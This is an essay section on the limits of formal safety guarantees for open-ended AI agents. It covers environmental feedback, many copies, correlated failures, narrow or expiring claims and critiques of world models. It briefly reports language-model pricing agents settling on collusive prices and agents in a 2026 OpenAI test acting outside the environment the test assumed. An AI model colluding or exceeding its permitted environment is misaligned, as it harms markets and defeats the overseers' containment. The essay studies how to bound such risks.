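### Why nobody knows the agent's sensitivity

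An analyst with an upper bound on the sensitivity $L$ could do without a full world model. The lender could calculate such a bound because a small change in its threshold affected only a narrow band of applicants, but an open-ended agent has no single setting like that threshold.

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) reject the assumption that an agent's environment is independent of the agent in their position paper, *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*. They describe how people change their habits, institutions change their rules and other algorithms retrain in response to an agent. For example, drivers may change how they drive when insurers base prices on monitored driving. In experiments, pricing agents built on language models have settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude.

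An agent that writes software, persuades people and trades can cause all three kinds of reaction. Other programmers build on its code, and attackers look for its habitual mistakes. Readers repeat its arguments to people who have never used it. Its trades move the prices that other traders respond to. A single measured value of $L$ would therefore cover reactions that differ greatly in strength and speed.

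Pilot deployments can only give a lower bound on $L$. If two versions of an agent are a distance of 0.1 apart and the distributions they bring about differ by 0.02, then $L$ is at least 0.02/0.1 = 0.2. This ratio could be far larger for an untested pair, for instance if one version crosses a threshold at which a regulator steps in.

The measurements are also difficult. Suppose the analyst collects 1,000 customer emails before a change and 1,000 after it. No two emails are identical, so the total variation distance between the two samples is 1 even if nothing has changed. She can instead compare a simple statistic, such as the share of emails that contain a complaint, but the distance between the full distributions may be much larger than the change in that share. She also needs to measure the distance between two agents, which is hard because a one-word change in an agent's instructions can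 alter its behaviour more than a long rewrite.

### From one copy to thousands

Even a reliable ceiling for one copy of an agent would not carry over to thousands. Let $D_k$ be the distribution when $k$ copies are running. Total variation distances along a chain add up to at least the distance between its ends, so

$$
\mathrm{TV}(D_0,D_N)\le\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathrm{TV}(D_{k-1},D_k).
$$

If every additional copy moves the distribution by at most 0.0001, 1,000 copies move it by at most 0.1, which raises a 1% limit on failures to 11%. The distribution moves by the full 0.1 if the copies' effects add up instead of cancelling.

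A pilot with one copy measures only the first term of the sum, and later terms can be much larger, as with the last ten walkers on the Millennium Bridge. The first term is also hard to measure. With a 1% failure rate and 10,000 test cases, the sampling error is about 0.1 percentage points, ten times the shift one copy might cause.

Copies also tend to act alike because they run the same model. Suppose each of 1,000 copies has a 0.1% chance of a serious error on any given day. If the errors are independent, there is a 63% chance of at least one error each day, but many errors on the same day are very unlikely. If all the errors have the same cause, such as a misleading news report that every copy reads, 99.9% of days pass without an error and on the remaining days all 1,000 copies fail together. The expected number of errors is one a day in both cases. A limit on the expected number would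 therefore allow both cases or rule out both, even if a bank could absorb one mistaken trade but not 1,000 at once.

Copies can also react to each other's effects. Trivedi and colleagues cite an analysis of automated electricity use in which many devices responded to the same price signal at once, then withdrew together when the price rose. Testing one device would not have revealed this. A developer can directly measure the effect of 1,000 copies only by running 1,000 copies among real people, which already means deploying the agent.

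### No settled point to recalibrate at

Recalibrating after people have adapted would solve much of this problem, but people may never finish adapting. Trivedi and colleagues point out that developers can update a model within days, while laws, skills and customs change over months or years. If people and institutions complete 5% of their remaining adaptation each month, and a developer releases a new version every two months, only about 10% of the adaptation to each version has happened when the next one replaces it. The developer's calibration data then mostly reflect adaptation to older versions.

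Other developers also release new versions, and fraudsters keep changing their methods. Even if nothing else changed, a stable model might not exist, and guarantees at equilibrium can become impossible once $L$ reaches 1.

There may also be several stable points. In a coordination problem, such as choosing a common payment system, many arrangements can persist once people adopt them. The timing and scale of a release can affect which one people end up with, and a bad one may be hard to leave. A bound calibrated at one stable point may not apply at another.

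Trivedi and colleagues go further and argue that an agent that aggressively exploits patterns in past data will undermine its own performance, because other parties adapt until the patterns disappear. Their formal argument assumes that these reactions hurt the agent's performance more than exploiting the patterns directly improves it, so it shows that the effect is possible, but not how common it is. They expect current methods to keep working in narrow domains.

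### Narrower claims

A developer can limit a claim to a particular task, place and period. For example, she might claim that a refund agent will pay the wrong amount in at most 0.1% of cases for one shop's regular customers until the end of the year. She then has to consider only how those customers and that shop might react.

Narrow claims work best when people's reactions have little effect on whether the system meets its specification. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI system that translates programs between programming languages. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to contain no security flaws of certain kinds, and people's opinions of the translator cannot change whether the two programs match.

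The refund claim doesn't cover harm outside the shop. Fraudsters might learn a trick from this agent and use it at other shops. The claim also assumes that nothing outside the shop changes, but if 1,000 shops each make such a claim, their agents together may change what customers everywhere expect. Each claim could then be wrong, even if it would have been correct had that shop been the only one to use an agent. A developer can address this by making the claim conditional on the number of copies in use elsewhere, although she may be unable to find out that number.

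The claim also needs a limit on the probability that the agent leaves its intended setting. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including this limit in the specification. In their example, a self-driving car follows a full set of rules in specified traffic scenarios and a smaller core of safety rules everywhere else, and monitors check for signs that it has left the specified scenarios.

### Fewer channels of influence

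A developer can also restrict how the agent affects the world. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI system that interacts only with a program for checking mathematical proofs. It has few ways to influence people because it communicates with them only to formalise and reason about mathematical statements.

Restricting what an agent may do can sometimes provide the missing ceiling on how far its environment shifts, even if nobody knows how strongly people react. Suppose an agent may write to at most 2% of a company's customers, and the other 98% behave exactly as before. The distribution of customers' behaviour then moves by at most 0.02 in total variation distance. The ceiling fails if customers talk to each other, because the other 98% may then change too. It is also too high for rare harms, because it raises a 0.1% limit on failures to 2.1%. To keep the limit to 0.2%, the agent could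 write to at most one customer in 1,000.

Trading limits work similarly. A copy of an agent that is allowed to trade up to £10,000 a day can account for 0.001% of a market with a daily volume of £1 billion, and 1,000 copies can account for 1%. The limit therefore has to apply to all the copies together, including those run for other customers.

These ceilings depend on the agent staying within its restrictions. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, agents in one of the company's tests acted outside the environment that the test assumed. A developer has to add the probability of such a failure to her bound, but may have little data to estimate it with.

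### Claims that expire

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a developer could verify a system for a limited period. If the developer could not verify it again at the end of that period, the system would shut down or switch to a safe mode. A shorter period leaves less time for its environment to change and fewer steps to verify.

Setting an expiry date for a risk bound requires a limit on how fast the distribution changes. If the failure rate is at most 0.1% today and the distribution moves by at most 0.0005 a week in total variation distance, the bound on the failure rate rises by 0.05 percentage points a week and reaches 0.5% after eight weeks. But the developer has to justify the 0.0005 figure, and a sudden reaction, such as a new regulation or a widely shared method of fraud, can move the distribution by more than that within a day.

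Each renewal should keep the same limit on failures, because resetting it to the latest rate would let the risk creep upwards, as in monitoring. The developer must also be able to let a claim lapse, which is difficult when people depend on the agent's work. Dalrymple and colleagues recognise this problem for the controller of a moving car and call for a trustworthy backup system. For an agent that does a hospital's administration, the backup might be a trained team paid to stand by.

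### The agent's effects in the world model

Dalrymple and colleagues propose including the agent's effects in the world model, but sceptics doubt that this is possible. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols with complete rules. Biology and chemistry have no such rules, and engineers could not measure the starting conditions of a real situation accurately enough for strong guarantees.

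Trivedi and colleagues also object that data from before a deployment cannot show how people respond to a capable system that they know exists. They add that people may change their behaviour because they expect the system to predict it, and that there are too many possible combinations of people, institutions and algorithms to calculate with.

These arguments are strongest against precise predictions. An over-approximating model only has to include the real reaction among those it allows. The difficulty is choosing which reactions to allow. If the model of an agent that writes persuasive messages allows readers to do whatever a message suggests, the risk bound could be close to 100%. Allowing fewer reactions would give a useful bound, but the developer would need evidence that no reader will react in a way the model excludes, even after months of conversation with later versions of the agent.

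Dalrymple and colleagues reply to the general objection that the world is too complex to model. They say the model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee weakens where knowledge is poor. This is reasonable, but for an open-ended agent the guarantee may become too weak to use.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then accurate enough world models must be possible. But a planner needs to predict only what matters for its plan and can correct mistakes along the way, whereas a verifier has to allow for every harmful outcome before the agent acts. The planner's knowledge may also be in a form that people cannot inspect, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a model of human behaviour may have to be less accurate to be understandable.

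Their last reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. An outside expert can then challenge a particular assumption, such as the claim that customers don't talk to each other. This is an advantage over an informal assurance, even if the final number is wrong.

Trivedi and colleagues prefer tests in which the other participants adapt to the agent. Such tests could help a developer check a world model by revealing reactions she had left out of it. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that the tests' value depends on whether the simulated participants respond as real people would. If a language model plays the customers, a developer still has to show that real customers don't react more strongly than the simulated ones.
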